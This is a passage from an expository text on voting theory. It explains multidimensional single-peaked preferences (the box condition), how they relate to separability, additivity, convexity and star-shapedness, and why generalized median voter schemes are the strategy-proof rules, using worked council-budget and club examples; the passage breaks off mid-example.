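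Voting theorists studied separable preferences over yes/no decisions before anyone had defined single-peakedness on a grid. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, considered voters who choose a subset of objects, such as candidates for a club. Each subset corresponds to a vector of yes/no decisions, one for each object. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, call an object good if having it alone is better than having nothing. Preferences are separable if adding a good object to any set improves the set and adding a bad one makes it worse. The peak is therefore the set of all the good objects.

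For sets, y is between the peak and z when y contains every object that is in both of them and no object that is in neither, so y agrees with the peak on every object on which z does. Under separability, therefore, changing one or more of the decisions in z to match the peak, while keeping those that already match, gives a better set. People with the same favourite set may disagree on any other comparison. For three objects, the 48 rankings counted earlier for each peak are exactly the separable ones, so 384 of the 40,320 rankings of the eight sets are separable.

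Some natural preferences over sets are not separable. Chatterji and Zeng's 2023 article gives the example of a club member who would rather admit one candidate than nobody, but does not want to admit everyone. With two candidates, Ana and Ben, such a member might rank the outcomes in the order Ana alone, Ben alone, neither, both. This member wants to admit Ben only if Ana is not admitted. "Neither" is in the box between "Ana alone" and "Ben alone", because it differs from each by only one decision, but the member ranks it last of the three.

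Nehring and Puppe discuss a similar limit in the case of EU member states deciding which issues to settle by majority voting. They find it plausible that a government would judge each issue on its own merits, which would make its preference separable. But a government that wants a certain amount of majority voting overall, whatever the issues, would not have a separable preference, because majority voting on one issue could substitute for majority voting on another.

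### Additive utilities

One way to construct a multidimensional single-peaked preference is to score each coordinate separately and add up the scores:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + u_K(x_K).

Suppose each u_k is single-peaked, rising strictly up to p_k and falling strictly after it. If y differs from z and is in the box between p and z, then y scores at least as much as z in every coordinate and strictly more in at least one. So y has the higher total, as the definition requires. If some vectors have equal totals, any way of breaking the ties still gives a multidimensional single-peaked ranking, since vectors that the definition compares never tie.

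For example, a councillor with peak (30, 30) might subtract 5 points for each level of overspending on the library and 1 point for each level of any other departure from the peak. The budget (40, 30) loses 5 points, while (10, 40) loses 3, two for the library and one for roads. This councillor therefore prefers (10, 40), even though it is farther from the peak.

Every additive preference is separable, since the score for one coordinate does not depend on the others. It follows that the resident's ranking of libraries and schools cannot come from an additive utility. Separable preferences need not be additive either if there are more than two objects. In the 2005 article, Barberà and colleagues give a counterexample with three objects, which could be a bridge, a clinic and a school:

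1. all three
2. clinic and school
3. bridge and school
4. bridge and clinic
5. bridge
6. clinic
7. school
8. nothing

Adding a project always improves the set, so the preference is separable, but no additive utility represents it. The bridge alone ranks above the clinic alone, yet the clinic and school together rank above the bridge and school. An additive utility would add the same amount for the school to both sides and leave the order unchanged. Under separability, the ranking of two worthwhile projects can depend on which others are chosen, although whether each is worth having cannot.

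Of the 48 separable rankings in which all three projects together come first, only 12 are additive. An additive ranking depends only on the order of the three single projects (six possibilities) and on whether the best project beats the other two combined.

Nehring and Puppe consider the full set of multidimensional single-peaked preferences too permissive for many purposes. They also study a narrower set, the additive utilities in which each u_k is concave, so each further step away from the peak lowers u_k by at least as much as the step before.

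This restriction rules out many rankings, but it does not force everyone with a given peak to rank any additional pair of vectors the same way. Suppose y is not in the box between p and z. Then in some coordinate, y is either farther from the peak than z on the same side or on the opposite side of the peak. A utility that subtracts a large amount for each step away from the peak on y's side in that coordinate, and a small amount for every other step, ranks z above y. This utility is concave in every coordinate because the amount subtracted per step is constant on each side of the peak.

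### Convexity

Economists often assume that preferences are convex. For divisible goods, this means that if two bundles are both at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. Multidimensional single-peakedness does not imply this. For a councillor with peak (30, 30), the definition leaves (40, 40) unranked against both (50, 30) and (30, 50). A councillor who would rather have one budget badly wrong than two slightly wrong may therefore rank (40, 40) below both, even though it is halfway between them. The councillor's best five vectors could then be the L-shaped set described earlier.

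The same thing can happen when any amount of money is possible. Suppose a councillor's total loss is the sum of the square roots of each budget's distance from 30. The utility is additive with a single-peaked term for each budget, so the preference is multidimensional single-peaked. The allocations (34, 30) and (30, 34) each give a loss of 2, but their midpoint, (32, 32), gives a loss of about 2.83. Bonifacio excludes such preferences by assuming strict convexity separately.

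Convex preferences need not be multidimensional single-peaked either. The councillor who wants to spend 60 thousand pounds in total has a convex preference, because the loss is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in the two budgets, but the preference does not meet the definition because the best amount for one budget depends on the amount chosen for the other.

A multidimensional single-peaked preference does satisfy a weaker form of convexity, which requires that along each slice the vectors at least as good as any given one form an unbroken stretch. Nehring and Puppe prove that, on grids and other median spaces, a preference is single-peaked if and only if it is convex and separable. They use "convex" in this weaker sense, and "separable" for a condition on neighbouring levels only.

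## Other ways to extend single-peakedness to vectors

Multidimensional single-peakedness, or the box condition for short, is one of several ways to extend Black's single-peakedness to vectors. The others require different comparisons. The definitions differ most in how much a person's preference over one coordinate may depend on the values of the other coordinates.

### Straight lines to the peak

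When amounts can vary continuously, we can draw a straight line from any vector to the peak and require things to get better all the way along it. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call such preferences *star-shaped*. There must be a peak p such that, for every other vector q and every number λ strictly between 0 and 1, p is better than the mixture

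λp + (1 − λ)q,

and the mixture is better than q. The mixture is a point on the segment from q to p, and it approaches p as λ grows. The name refers to the set of vectors at least as good as a given one. A straight line from the peak to any vector in this set stays inside it, as it would in a star centred on the peak. For the councillor whose loss is the sum of the square roots of each budget's distance from 30, the set really is a four-pointed star.

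A mixture of p and q is between them in every coordinate, so it is in their box. The box condition therefore implies star-shapedness. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav et al., 2025) proves this for divisions of a public budget. The converse fails, because a box usually contains many vectors that are not on the line between p and q.

Suppose a town is planning its bus service, and a resident has a favourite number of buses and a favourite number of drivers. Let x and y be the amounts by which a plan exceeds these numbers, in tens, so the peak is (0, 0). The resident's utility is

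u(x, y) = −(x² + y² − 1.6xy).

Moving a plan part of the way to the peak multiplies x and y by the same factor t < 1, and so multiplies the loss by t². The loss equals 0.1(x + y)² + 0.9(x − y)², which is positive everywhere except at the peak. The preference is therefore star-shaped. It is also convex, because the loss is a sum of squares of linear expressions.

But the resident prefers (1, 1), ten extra buses and ten extra drivers, to (1, 0), ten extra buses without drivers for them. The utilities are −0.4 and −1. The box condition requires the opposite ranking, because (1, 0) is in the box between the peak and (1, 1).

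Buses and drivers are complements here because having more of one makes extra units of the other more valuable. Ten extra drivers lower the resident's utility by 1 at their favourite number of buses, but raise it by 0.6 when there are also ten extra buses. Every slice is still single-peaked, but the best number of drivers depends on the number of buses, so the projection condition fails. It also fails for the councillor who wants to spend 60 thousand pounds in total, for whom the two budgets are substitutes. Changing −1.6xy to +1.6xy in the formula would make buses and drivers substitutes, and the resident would then prefer (1, −1) to (1, 0).

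With continuous amounts, even a weak interaction of this kind violates the box condition. If the coefficient is c instead of 1.6, the best y for a given x is cx/2, which is zero only when x is. On a grid, a preference with a weak interaction can still meet the condition. With five levels for each coordinate and the peak at the centre, the best available y is 0 for every x as long as c is between −1/2 and 1/2. Whether a preference meets the condition also depends on the coordinates. The resident's preference would meet it if the town described each plan by x + y and x − y.

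### Star-shapedness on a grid

Star-shapedness is much weaker when only some amounts are available. On the council's grid with the peak at (30, 30), only eight vectors have another grid vector strictly between them and the peak on a straight line. Star-shapedness therefore ranks 32 of the 300 pairs, 24 of which include the peak, while the box condition ranks 96.

With yes/no decisions, the straight line between two vectors never passes through a third, so every strict ranking is star-shaped. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) has an example of a shopper who would rather buy nothing than buns without burgers. If her favourite outcome is to buy both, star-shapedness allows her preference but the box condition excludes it, because "buns alone" is in the box between "both" and "nothing".

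### Adding separability

Border and Jordan obtain their main positive results for preferences that are both star-shaped and separable. Such preferences meet the box condition, because star-shapedness makes a person's ranking of each coordinate single-peaked, which is enough when preferences are separable. The box condition also implies star-shapedness, so a separable preference is star-shaped exactly when it meets the box condition.

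Border and Jordan used the box property in a proof twelve years before Barberà and colleagues made it the definition of single-peakedness. They argue that if a voter's peak is at one corner of a box, the opposite corner is the voter's worst point in the box.

The box condition allows some preferences that are not separable, such as the earlier ranking of library sizes with and without a school, but when amounts are continuous it excludes all non-separable quadratic preferences. Border and Jordan note that quadratic preferences are separable only if they have no cross-terms, such as 1.6xy, and any cross-term there also violates the box condition. They prove that strategy-proof, unanimous voting rules decide each coordinate separately when preferences are separable and star-shaped, but must be dictatorial if quadratic preferences may have even small cross-terms.

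### Comparing distances

Peleg and Sudhölter's version of the box condition uses city-block distance only to determine whether one vector is on the way from the peak to another. A stronger condition ranks y above z whenever y is closer to the peak by that distance, even if the two are in opposite directions from the peak.

Like the ranking by number of steps from the peak, every such ranking meets the box condition. The converse fails for a function from Amster and colleagues,

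u(x, y) = −(x² + y⁴),

with the peak at (0, 0). The loss rises as either coordinate moves away from 0, so the box condition holds. Yet (2.5, 0) has a loss of 6.25 and (0, 2) a loss of 16, so the person prefers (2.5, 0), which is farther from the peak. Of the 2,024 multidimensional single-peaked rankings of a grid with three levels for each of two budgets, 960 respect city-block distance, if vectors at equal distances can be in either order.

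Amster and colleagues use the same function to show that the box condition allows a person's priorities to change with the size of the departure from the peak. Someone might barely notice small errors in the roads budget but care a great deal about large ones. Under city-block distance, straight-line distance and other standard distances, two vectors keep their ranking when both move the same fraction of the way to the peak. Under this function, (1, 1) beats (0, 2), but after both move nine-tenths of the way, (0, 0.2) beats (0.1, 0.1).

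Much of the research on dividing a public budget nevertheless assumes that people want to minimise city-block distance. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, object that this assumption ignores whether every recipient gets something. In their example, someone wants to divide the time at a conference among three countries in shares of 10, 40 and 50 per cent. Shares of 0, 45 and 55 per cent are 20 points from this ideal, and shares of 10, 51 and 39 per cent are 22 points from it. City-block distance therefore favours the first division, although it gives one country no time at all. The box condition does not rank the two divisions, because neither is between the other and the ideal.

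City-block distance also treats increases and cuts alike, and treats all spending items alike. Amster and colleagues tested both assumptions in polls of an Israeli online panel. Participants stated their ideal budget and then chose between pairs of other budgets. In one poll, the researchers then reversed every departure from the ideal, turning increases into cuts and vice versa, and only 3 of 61 participants made matching choices every time. In another, they moved the departures to different items, and 8 of 73 participants were fully consistent. Allowing one mismatch raises these numbers to 16 and 24, still a minority in each poll. These results count against distance-based preferences but not against the box condition, which requires neither kind of symmetry.

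### Treating everything in between as a compromise

Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices*, distinguish two ways of basing single-peakedness on the same betweenness relation. The first is the box condition. The second treats every vector between x and z as a compromise and requires that it not be worse than both. This second condition is Arrow's ban on valleys, applied to all triples of vectors and relaxed to allow ties.

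The two versions are equivalent for strict rankings on a line, but with two or more coordinates no preference can satisfy both. If the peak is (30, 30), the box condition ranks (30, 50) and (50, 30) above (50, 50). But (50, 50) is between those two vectors in each coordinate, so the other version does not allow it to be worse than both.

Savaglio and Vannucci consider the compromise version arguably more natural for structures such as grids, and they object that the box condition allows many local peaks. For example, a walk from (30, 50) through (50, 50) to (50, 30) gets worse and then better. But the compromise version makes the strong assumption that a vector wrong in two coordinates is exactly as bad as the worse of the two vectors wrong in only one of them. Someone whose favourite outcome is building both a clinic and a bridge, and who cares more about the bridge, would have to be indifferent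 between building only the clinic and building nothing. The condition therefore suits someone who judges a plan only by its largest departure from the peak, but not someone for whom separate disappointments add up.

### Putting every vector on one line

Another approach is to list all the vectors in a single order and require ordinary single-peakedness on that list. Any ranking is single-peaked on some list, such as the ranking itself, so the condition is restrictive only when the list is fixed in advance or shared by a group.

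One way is to order the vectors by cost. Suppose a clinic costs 1 million pounds, a school 2 million and a bridge slightly more than 3 million. From cheapest to most expensive, the possible packages are nothing, the clinic, the school, the clinic and school, the bridge, the clinic and bridge, the school and bridge, and all three. Of the 40,320 possible rankings of these packages, 128 are single-peaked with respect to this order.

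Hodge, Brown and Ha (2013), in *Single-Peaked Preferences over Multidimensional Binary Alternatives*, study lists of this kind for yes/no decisions and call them base orders. They prove that if a base order is itself separable, as an order by total cost is, then preferences single-peaked on it are nonseparable except in the most trivial cases.

If a list is separable, the only separable rankings that are single-peaked on it are the list itself and its reverse. A single-peaked ranking puts one end of the list last. A separable ranking of yes/no vectors has opposites in first and last place, and the two ends of a separable list are also opposites, such as "nothing" and "all three". A ranking with both properties must therefore start at one end of the list and finish at the other, and single-peakedness then fixes the order in between.

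In the example, this leaves one person who always wants the cheaper package and another who always wants the more expensive one. In the other 126 single-peaked rankings, whether a resident wants one project depends on which others the town builds. For instance, a resident whose favourite package is the school alone must prefer the clinic alone to nothing, but does not want the clinic if the town builds the school. By contrast, with yes/no decisions, the box condition allows all the separable rankings and no others.

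The order in which the packages are listed affects how many single-peaked rankings are separable. With only a clinic and a bridge to decide on, listing the packages by cost gives "nothing, clinic, bridge, both", and two of the eight single-peaked rankings are separable. If neighbouring packages differ by one project, as in "nothing, clinic, both, bridge", four of the eight are.

Hodge and colleagues also ask when the same ranking can be single-peaked on two different base orders. Apart from reversals, which never affect single-peakedness, this happens exactly when the orders differ by a swap of their two central elements. In the example with three projects, those elements are the bridge and the package of clinic and school, which would change places if the bridge cost slightly less than 3 million pounds. The rankings that are single-peaked on both orders are the 40 that put these two packages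 in the top two places. Any other ranking that is single-peaked on a separable base order determines that order, except for its direction. Hodge and colleagues use this result to count the single-peaked rankings.

### One ranking for each criterion

The conditions so far all concern one overall ranking per person. In *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, List (2002) instead gives each person several rankings of the same alternatives, one for each dimension. In his example, people rank industrial policies separately by economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability. These dimensions are criteria for judging a whole policy, whereas the council's library and roads budgets are parts of the decision itself.

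List starts with the political theorist David Miller's 1992 suggestion that people's preferences fail to be single-peaked because each person has merged several issues into one ranking, and that groups should separate the issues before deciding. List grants that separating them may produce *intradimensional single-peakedness*, meaning that for each dimension, there is some ordering of the alternatives on which everyone's ranking for that dimension is single-peaked. The orderings can differ between dimensions.

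The group must still combine these rankings into one social ranking. List imposes two of Arrow's conditions. If everyone ranks x above y on every dimension, the group must rank x above y, and the group's ranking of x and y can depend only on how people rank those two alternatives. He proves that, with at least three alternatives, every procedure that meets these conditions has a dominant dimension. Whenever everyone prefers x to y on that dimension, the group ranks x above y, however people rank them on the other dimensions.

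The result is easier to understand if we treat each person's ranking on each dimension as a separate voter. Voters from the same dimension share an ordering, which is enough to avoid a dictator within that dimension. But voters from different dimensions may not share one, so Arrow's problem reappears between dimensions.

One procedure that meets the conditions takes a majority vote on the most important dimension and uses the next dimension only to break ties. If the number of people is odd and nobody is indifferent, there are no ties, so the other dimensions never affect the result. List thinks such a hierarchy can be defensible when people agree on which dimension matters most. But he cites a study suggesting that parties in elections often disagree more about priorities than about the best policy on a given issue.

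He also points out that the problem disappears if the group can split the decision and settle each part on a single dimension. The council can do this with its two budgets, although an industrial policy may come as a package. The stronger condition that preferences are single-peaked overall would also solve the problem, but it is less plausible here, since the dimensions were separated because preferences were not single-peaked overall.

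### Implications and assumptions

List's condition does not directly imply anything about an overall ranking, because it does not specify how a person weighs one dimension against another. The table compares it with the other conditions, treating attributes as the coordinates of a vector or, in List's case, as the criteria.

| Condition | What it implies | Assumption about interaction between attributes |
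|---|---|---|
| Decreasing in city-block distance | Box condition and star-shapedness | A step away from the peak counts the same in every attribute and direction |
| Separable and star-shaped | Box condition | The ranking of one attribute's values never depends on the other attributes |
| Box condition | Star-shapedness, but not separability | The best value of each attribute never depends on the others, but the ranking of values on opposite sides of it may |
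| Star-shaped | None of the other conditions | Attributes may be complements or substitutes, as long as moving straight towards the peak is an improvement |
| Compromise version | Failure of the box condition, with two or more coordinates | Being wrong on two attributes is as bad as being wrong on the worse one alone |
| Single-peaked on one list of all vectors | With yes/no decisions and a separable list, failure of separability in all but two rankings | The list determines the interaction; ordering by cost tends to make projects substitutes |
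| Intradimensional single-peakedness | Nothing about the overall ranking | None, because the weights of the criteria remain open |

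## Strategy-proof voting one coordinate at a time

The box condition first appeared in a 1993 article by Barberà and colleagues on which voting rules are strategy-proof when a decision has several parts. They found that the answer for a line carries over almost unchanged. The council can use one rule of Moulin's kind for the library budget and another for the roads budget, each based only on the councillors' favourite amounts for that budget. If everyone's preferences meet the box condition, nobody gains by lying. Conversely, any strategy-proof rule that can produce every vector on the grid works in this way.

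### Winning coalitions at each level

A council can choose a library budget by voting on whether it should be at most 10 thousand pounds, at most 20 thousand, and so on. Each councillor's peak determines their answers. Someone with a peak of 20 thousand would say no to "at most 10 thousand" and yes to every later question. The council also needs a rule for which groups of councillors can settle each question. Nehring and Puppe call this method "voting by issues".

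A *left-coalition system* for coordinate k assigns to each value ξ of the coordinate a family L_k(ξ) of winning coalitions, the groups able to keep the outcome at or below ξ. In Barberà and colleagues' 1999 definition, each family contains at least one coalition, the empty group never wins, and three conditions hold.

- Adding members to a winning coalition gives another winning coalition.
- A coalition that wins at one value also wins at every higher value.
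- At the highest value, every non-empty coalition wins.

A *generalized median voter scheme*, or scheme for short, has one left-coalition system for each coordinate. In coordinate k, it chooses the smallest value ξ for which the voters with peaks at or below ξ form a winning coalition. If pⁱ is the peak that voter i reports, this is

f_k = min{ξ : {i : pⁱ_k ≤ ξ} ∈ L_k(ξ)}.

The conditions make the answers to the yes/no questions consistent. As ξ rises, the set of voters with peaks at or below it can only grow, and a winning coalition still wins when ξ rises or voters join it, so the answer changes from no to yes once and never changes back. If a coalition could win at 20 but not at 30, the council might decide that the budget should be at most 20 and also more than 30. Every scheme is also unanimous. If all the peaks have the value v in some coordinate, the outcome there cannot be below v,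 because no voter's peak is, and it cannot be above v, because the whole electorate wins at v.

The coordinatewise median is a special case. With an odd number of voters, let the winning coalitions at every value except the highest be the majorities. The chosen value in each coordinate is then the smallest one with a majority of peaks at or below it, which is the median peak.

Different coordinates can have different coalitions. In *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, Barberà gives an example with three voters. One coordinate of the outcome is the median of all three peaks. The other is the lower of voter 1's and voter 2's peaks, which is the highest value they both support, so voter 3 has no influence on it.

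Weighted votes also fit the definition. Border and Jordan mention a rule that an Iranian oil consortium adopted in 1954 to set the country's yearly output. Each member company named an amount, and the consortium chose the largest amount such that companies holding at least 70 per cent of the shares had named that much or more. Companies with more than 30 per cent between them could therefore keep output from exceeding any level they chose.

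The same scheme can be described by listing, for each value, the coalitions able to push the outcome above it. Barberà and colleagues showed in 1999 that these are the coalitions that share a member with every coalition able to keep the outcome at or below that value. In the consortium, any group with 70 per cent of the shares has a member in common with every group that has more than 30 per cent.

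### The median with two budgets

Each budget has five levels, numbered 1 to 5, so (1, 4) means 10 thousand pounds for the library and 40 thousand for roads. The three councillors, Asha, Bruno and Carol, have peaks (1, 4), (2, 1) and (4, 3). The council uses the coordinatewise median, so any two councillors form a winning coalition.

| Level | Library peak at or below it | Roads peak at or below it |
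|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asha | Bruno |
| 2 | Asha, Bruno | Bruno |
| 3 | Asha, Bruno | Bruno, Carol |
| 4 | all three | all three |
| 5 | all three | all three |

Two names first appear at level 2 for the library and level 3 for roads, so the outcome is (2, 3), which is nobody's peak.

Asha wants a smaller library budget and a larger roads budget. Her colleagues' library peaks are 2 and 4, so by changing her report she can put the median only at 2, 3 or 4. Their roads peaks are 1 and 3, so she can put the roads budget only at 1, 2 or 3. She can combine these in any way, which gives her nine possible outcomes, the box [2, 4] × [1, 3].

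The truthful outcome (2, 3) is the corner of this box nearest to her peak, (1, 4). Every outcome she can reach has a library budget of at least 2 and a roads budget of at most 3, so (2, 3) is between her peak and each of them. If her preference meets the box condition, she ranks (2, 3) above the other eight outcomes and cannot gain by lying.

Carol can reach the box [1, 2] × [1, 4], and (2, 3) is again between her peak, (4, 3), and every point in it. But suppose Carol cares mainly about the total and wants to spend 70 thousand pounds. If she reports her true peak, the total is only 50 thousand. If she reports (4, 4) instead, the roads median rises to 4 and the total to 60 thousand, which she prefers. Her preference violates the box condition, which requires her to rank (2, 3) above (2, 4).

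### Why lying is useless in general

The argument for Asha works for every scheme. Take any voter and fix everyone else's reports. In coordinate k, let a be the smallest value v such that the other voters with peaks at or below v would win if this voter joined them, and let b be the smallest v such that they would win without this voter. Adding a member to a winning coalition never makes it lose, so a is at most b.

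Suppose the voter reports t. At values below t the voter is not part of the coalition, so it wins only from b upwards. At t and above the voter has joined, so it wins from a upwards. The outcome is therefore

min(b, max(a, t)),

which is the median of a, t and b, as in Weymark's proof for a line. Plotted against t, the outcome is flat, then rises one for one, then is flat again. The graph has corners, and Border and Jordan prove that when amounts are continuous, a rule of this kind whose outcome varies smoothly with every peak must be constant or dictatorial.

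A voter's *option set* is the set of outcomes the voter can bring about, given the others' reports. Since the voter can report any vector, the option set of a scheme is a box, with an interval from a_k to b_k in each coordinate k. Let p be the voter's true peak, x the outcome of reporting it, and y any other option. In each coordinate, x_k is the value in the interval nearest to p_k, so it is between p_k and y_k. Therefore x is in the box between p and y, and the box condition ranks x above y. This holds whatever the other voters report, so the scheme is strategy-proof.

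This proof doesn't require preferences to be separable. It covers the resident who prefers a small library to a large one if there is no school next to it, but a large one to a small one if there is. If this resident can bring about both a small and a large library, they can also bring about a medium one, because the available sizes form an unbroken range. Medium is their favourite, and they get it by reporting truthfully. They never have to choose between small and large, the only comparison that depends on the school.

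### Every other rule fails

Two theorems show that any rule trading one budget against the other, instead of deciding each coordinate separately as these schemes do, must give someone a reason to lie. The theorems assume different sets of alternatives and preferences.

Border and Jordan let each of the m coordinates be any real number. Their voters have separable, star-shaped preferences, which all meet the box condition. They prove that a unanimous rule is strategy-proof exactly when it consists of m unanimous, strategy-proof rules for a line, each using only the voters' peaks in its own coordinate.

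Barberà and colleagues proved in 1993 that when voters can have any multidimensional single-peaked preferences over a finite grid, every *onto*, strategy-proof rule is a generalized median voter scheme. Such a rule is therefore tops-only and decides each coordinate separately. A rule is onto if every vector is the outcome for some list of preferences.

A strategy-proof rule is onto exactly when it is unanimous. Border and Jordan give the argument. Suppose the outcome is x for some list of preferences, and let voters switch one at a time to a preference with peak x. The outcome must stay at x after each switch, since otherwise the voter who just switched could get x by reporting the old preference. Once everyone has switched, every peak is x and the outcome is still x. Without the onto requirement, other rules are also strategy-proof, such as a majority vote between (1, 1) and (5, 5), which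 is not tops-only.

Strategy-proofness is harder to satisfy on a larger domain, because it includes more preferences that might give a voter a reason to lie. The proof that schemes are strategy-proof covers every preference that meets the box condition. The converse is more informative on a smaller domain, where more rules could be strategy-proof, and Border and Jordan need only separable quadratic preferences, whose loss is a weighted sum of squared distances from the peak. But the converse fails if everyone ranks vectors by straight-line distance from their peak, because Border and Jordan find a strategy-proof rule for that domain that does not split into coordinates.

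Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, extend Border and Jordan's theorem to a broader class of single-peaked preferences and to some sets of outcomes that are not boxes. For those sets, the coalitions have to satisfy an extra condition.

### Why option sets have to be boxes

A rule is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each voter the alternative they like best in their option set. If option sets are always boxes, the rest of the 1993 theorem follows quickly.

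A voter who meets the box condition most prefers the vector in a box that is nearest to their peak in every coordinate. Two voters with the same peak would choose the same vector, so the rule is tops-only. Each voter's favourite roads budget then affects only the roads outcome, so the library outcome depends only on the library peaks. The rule therefore splits into a separate rule for each coordinate. Each of these is unanimous and strategy-proof on a line, and Moulin's results and their extensions give its form.

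Two short arguments show that with two voters, an option set must be a box. Suppose Asha reports a preference with peak p. Bruno's option set is the set of outcomes he can then bring about, and it contains p because he can report the same peak.

The option set has no gaps between p and any other option. Suppose Bruno can get x but not y, which is between p and x. If the box between y and x contains other options, we can replace x with the one nearest to y, so that x is the only option in the box. If Bruno's peak is y and he ranks everything in this box above everything outside it, he would get x. Asha prefers y to x because y is between her peak and x, and she can get y by reporting it as her peak, which makes the vote unanimous. So the rule would not be strategy-proof.

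The set of outcomes Bruno can get, given Asha's report, can't be missing a corner either. Suppose the decision is whether to build a clinic and whether to build a bridge. Asha wants neither, and given her report, Bruno can get neither project, the clinic alone or the bridge alone, but not both. Suppose Asha prefers the clinic alone to the bridge alone. (If she doesn't, the same argument works with the two projects swapped.) Bruno's favourite is to build both, and his second choice could be either project.

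1. If Bruno's second choice is the bridge, the outcome is the bridge alone. Asha must be unable to get the clinic alone, since she would prefer it.
2. Now suppose that Asha's favourite had been the clinic alone, followed by both projects. Facing the same Bruno, she can't get the clinic alone, but she can get both by agreeing with him, so the outcome is both.
3. If Bruno's second choice is the clinic, then an Asha who wants neither project gets the clinic alone. An Asha whose favourite is the clinic alone could copy her report, so she must get the clinic alone as well.
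4. When Asha's favourite is the clinic alone, a Bruno whose second choice is the clinic therefore gets the clinic alone. By pretending that his second choice is the bridge, he would get both projects, which is his favourite outcome.

The same argument rules out a missing corner anywhere on a larger grid, with the missing vector in place of "both" and two vectors, each one step nearer to Asha's peak, in place of the single projects.

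With more voters, copying one colleague's peak no longer makes the vote unanimous, so the proof needs further steps. Border and Jordan give a different proof that works for any number of voters. They first show that, in each coordinate, the outcome is never below the lowest peak or above the highest. If all the voters agree on every coordinate but one, the outcome must therefore match their peaks on the agreed coordinates, and the rule acts as a rule for a line on the remaining one. Border and Jordan then use voters who care almost only about a single coordinate to prove that this line rule is the same whatever values the voters agree on elsewhere, and that it still determines the coordinate when they disagree about everything. Finally, they replace quadratic preferences with other separable ones, one voter at a time.

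Chatterji and Zeng obtain decomposition for many domains of hybrid preferences, with multidimensional single-peaked preferences as a special case. Here too, a key step in the proof is to show that strategy-proof rules are tops-only.

The theorem means that a council loses nothing by asking each councillor for two numbers instead of a ranking of 25 vectors. Likewise, a club with ten candidates needs only ten answers from each member, not a ranking of 1,024 possible intakes. The council can also settle the two budgets at separate meetings, in either order, without changing the outcome.

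### When one part affects another

Border and Jordan proved that even small cross-terms between coordinates force a dictatorship. The reason is simple when two voters each control one coordinate. Suppose Asha sets the library budget and Bruno sets the roads budget, both measured as changes from current levels, so they can be negative. This rule is strategy-proof when preferences are separable.

Now suppose Asha's peak is (0, 0) but her loss is x² + y² + xy, where x is the library budget and y the roads budget. For a given y, her best x is −y/2. Bruno's peak is (1, 2), and he ranks outcomes by their straight-line distance from it. If the rule ignores Asha's cross-term, the outcome is (0, 2). Asha prefers (−1, 2), and she can get it by reporting a separable preference with a library peak of −1.

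The rule could instead use her cross-term to choose the library budget she likes best given Bruno's roads budget. The outcome is then (−1, 2), two units from Bruno's peak. But Bruno's roads report now also affects the library budget. If he reports a roads peak of 1, the outcome is (−0.5, 1), only about 1.8 units from his peak. Both versions of the rule give someone a reason to lie, and only a rule that depends on a single voter's report avoids this.

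### The outcome as the group's peak

In their 1993 article, Barberà and colleagues treat the vector that a rule chooses as the group's own peak. This lets them view the rule as a social welfare function in Arrow's sense, which turns individual preferences into a group preference. They prove that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when this social welfare function satisfies a monotonicity property. Monotonicity in voting means, roughly, that gaining support never hurts an option.

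On a grid, we can state such a property for neighbouring values. Whatever the roads budget, someone whose library peak is 20 or lower prefers 20 to 30, and someone whose library peak is 30 or higher prefers 30 to 20. A person's peak is equivalent to a complete list of these comparisons. We can read the group's peak in the same way, so the group prefers 20 to 30 if the library outcome is 20 or lower.

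In a scheme, the group's comparison of two neighbouring values depends only on how the members compare those two values. If the group prefers 20 to 30, it still does when more members come to prefer 20. Conversely, any unanimous rule with these properties must be a scheme. The coalitions that win at 20 are those whose preference for 20 over 30 becomes the group's preference even if everyone else disagrees. Any larger coalition containing one of them also wins, because added support for 20 cannot reverse the group's preference. A coalition that wins at 20 also wins at higher values, because the group's comparisons must all come from one peak.

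The rounded mean of the peaks fails this test. When the councillor at 20 lowered the outcome from 30 to 20 by reporting 10, no member's ranking of 20 and 30 changed, but the group's ranking of them reversed.

This independence condition is also weaker than the one in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies to every pair of alternatives rather than only to neighbouring values of one coordinate.

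### Phantoms for each coordinate

If a rule must treat all voters alike, only the size of a coalition can matter. Moulin's median formula then gives the outcome on each coordinate, with n − 1 phantom voters chosen independently for that coordinate. Suppose the council puts the two library phantoms at levels 3 and 4 to resist cuts, and keeps the plain median for roads by putting phantoms at 1 and 5. With the peaks of Asha, Bruno and Carol, the library budget is the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which is 3, so the outcome changes from (2, 3) to (3, 3).

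With three voters and five levels, there are 15 ways to place two phantoms. With two budgets, there are therefore 15 × 15 = 225 anonymous, onto and strategy-proof rules, and the box condition gives no reason to prefer one to another.

For yes/no decisions, placing the phantoms is the same as choosing a quota from 1 to n for each decision. For example, a club can admit each candidate who gets at least q votes, and q may differ between candidates. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou characterised these rules and their non-anonymous counterparts two years before the general theorem. In the non-anonymous version, which they called voting by committees, each candidate has a separate family of coalitions, any of which can admit that candidate.

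Schemes that treat voters differently need more phantoms. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, describe such a scheme on a line by giving each group of voters a fixed ballot, or phantom. The outcome is the smallest value α such that some group's peaks and fixed ballot are all at or below α. A group's fixed ballot is the lowest value at which the group is a winning coalition. Like Moulin's phantoms, these ballots are the outcomes when every voter reports one of the two extremes, and *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* shows that they determine the whole rule. Border and Jordan show that a unanimous rule for n voters can have as many as 2ⁿ − 2 different phantoms in a single coordinate, which is six for three voters and 1,022 for ten.

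### Agreements between voters

Under a strategy-proof rule, no single voter can gain by lying. On a line, no group can gain by lying together either, as Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*. Suppose the members of a group would all gain if the outcome rose from x to some higher value. Their peaks must all be above x, so none of them belongs to the coalition that keeps the outcome from rising above x. That coalition still wins whatever the group reports. The same reasoning applies if they would all gain from a lower outcome.

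With two coordinates, people can trade. Suppose the town builds a clinic if at least one of two residents votes for it, and likewise a bridge. The residents' rankings, based on an example from Barberà, are:

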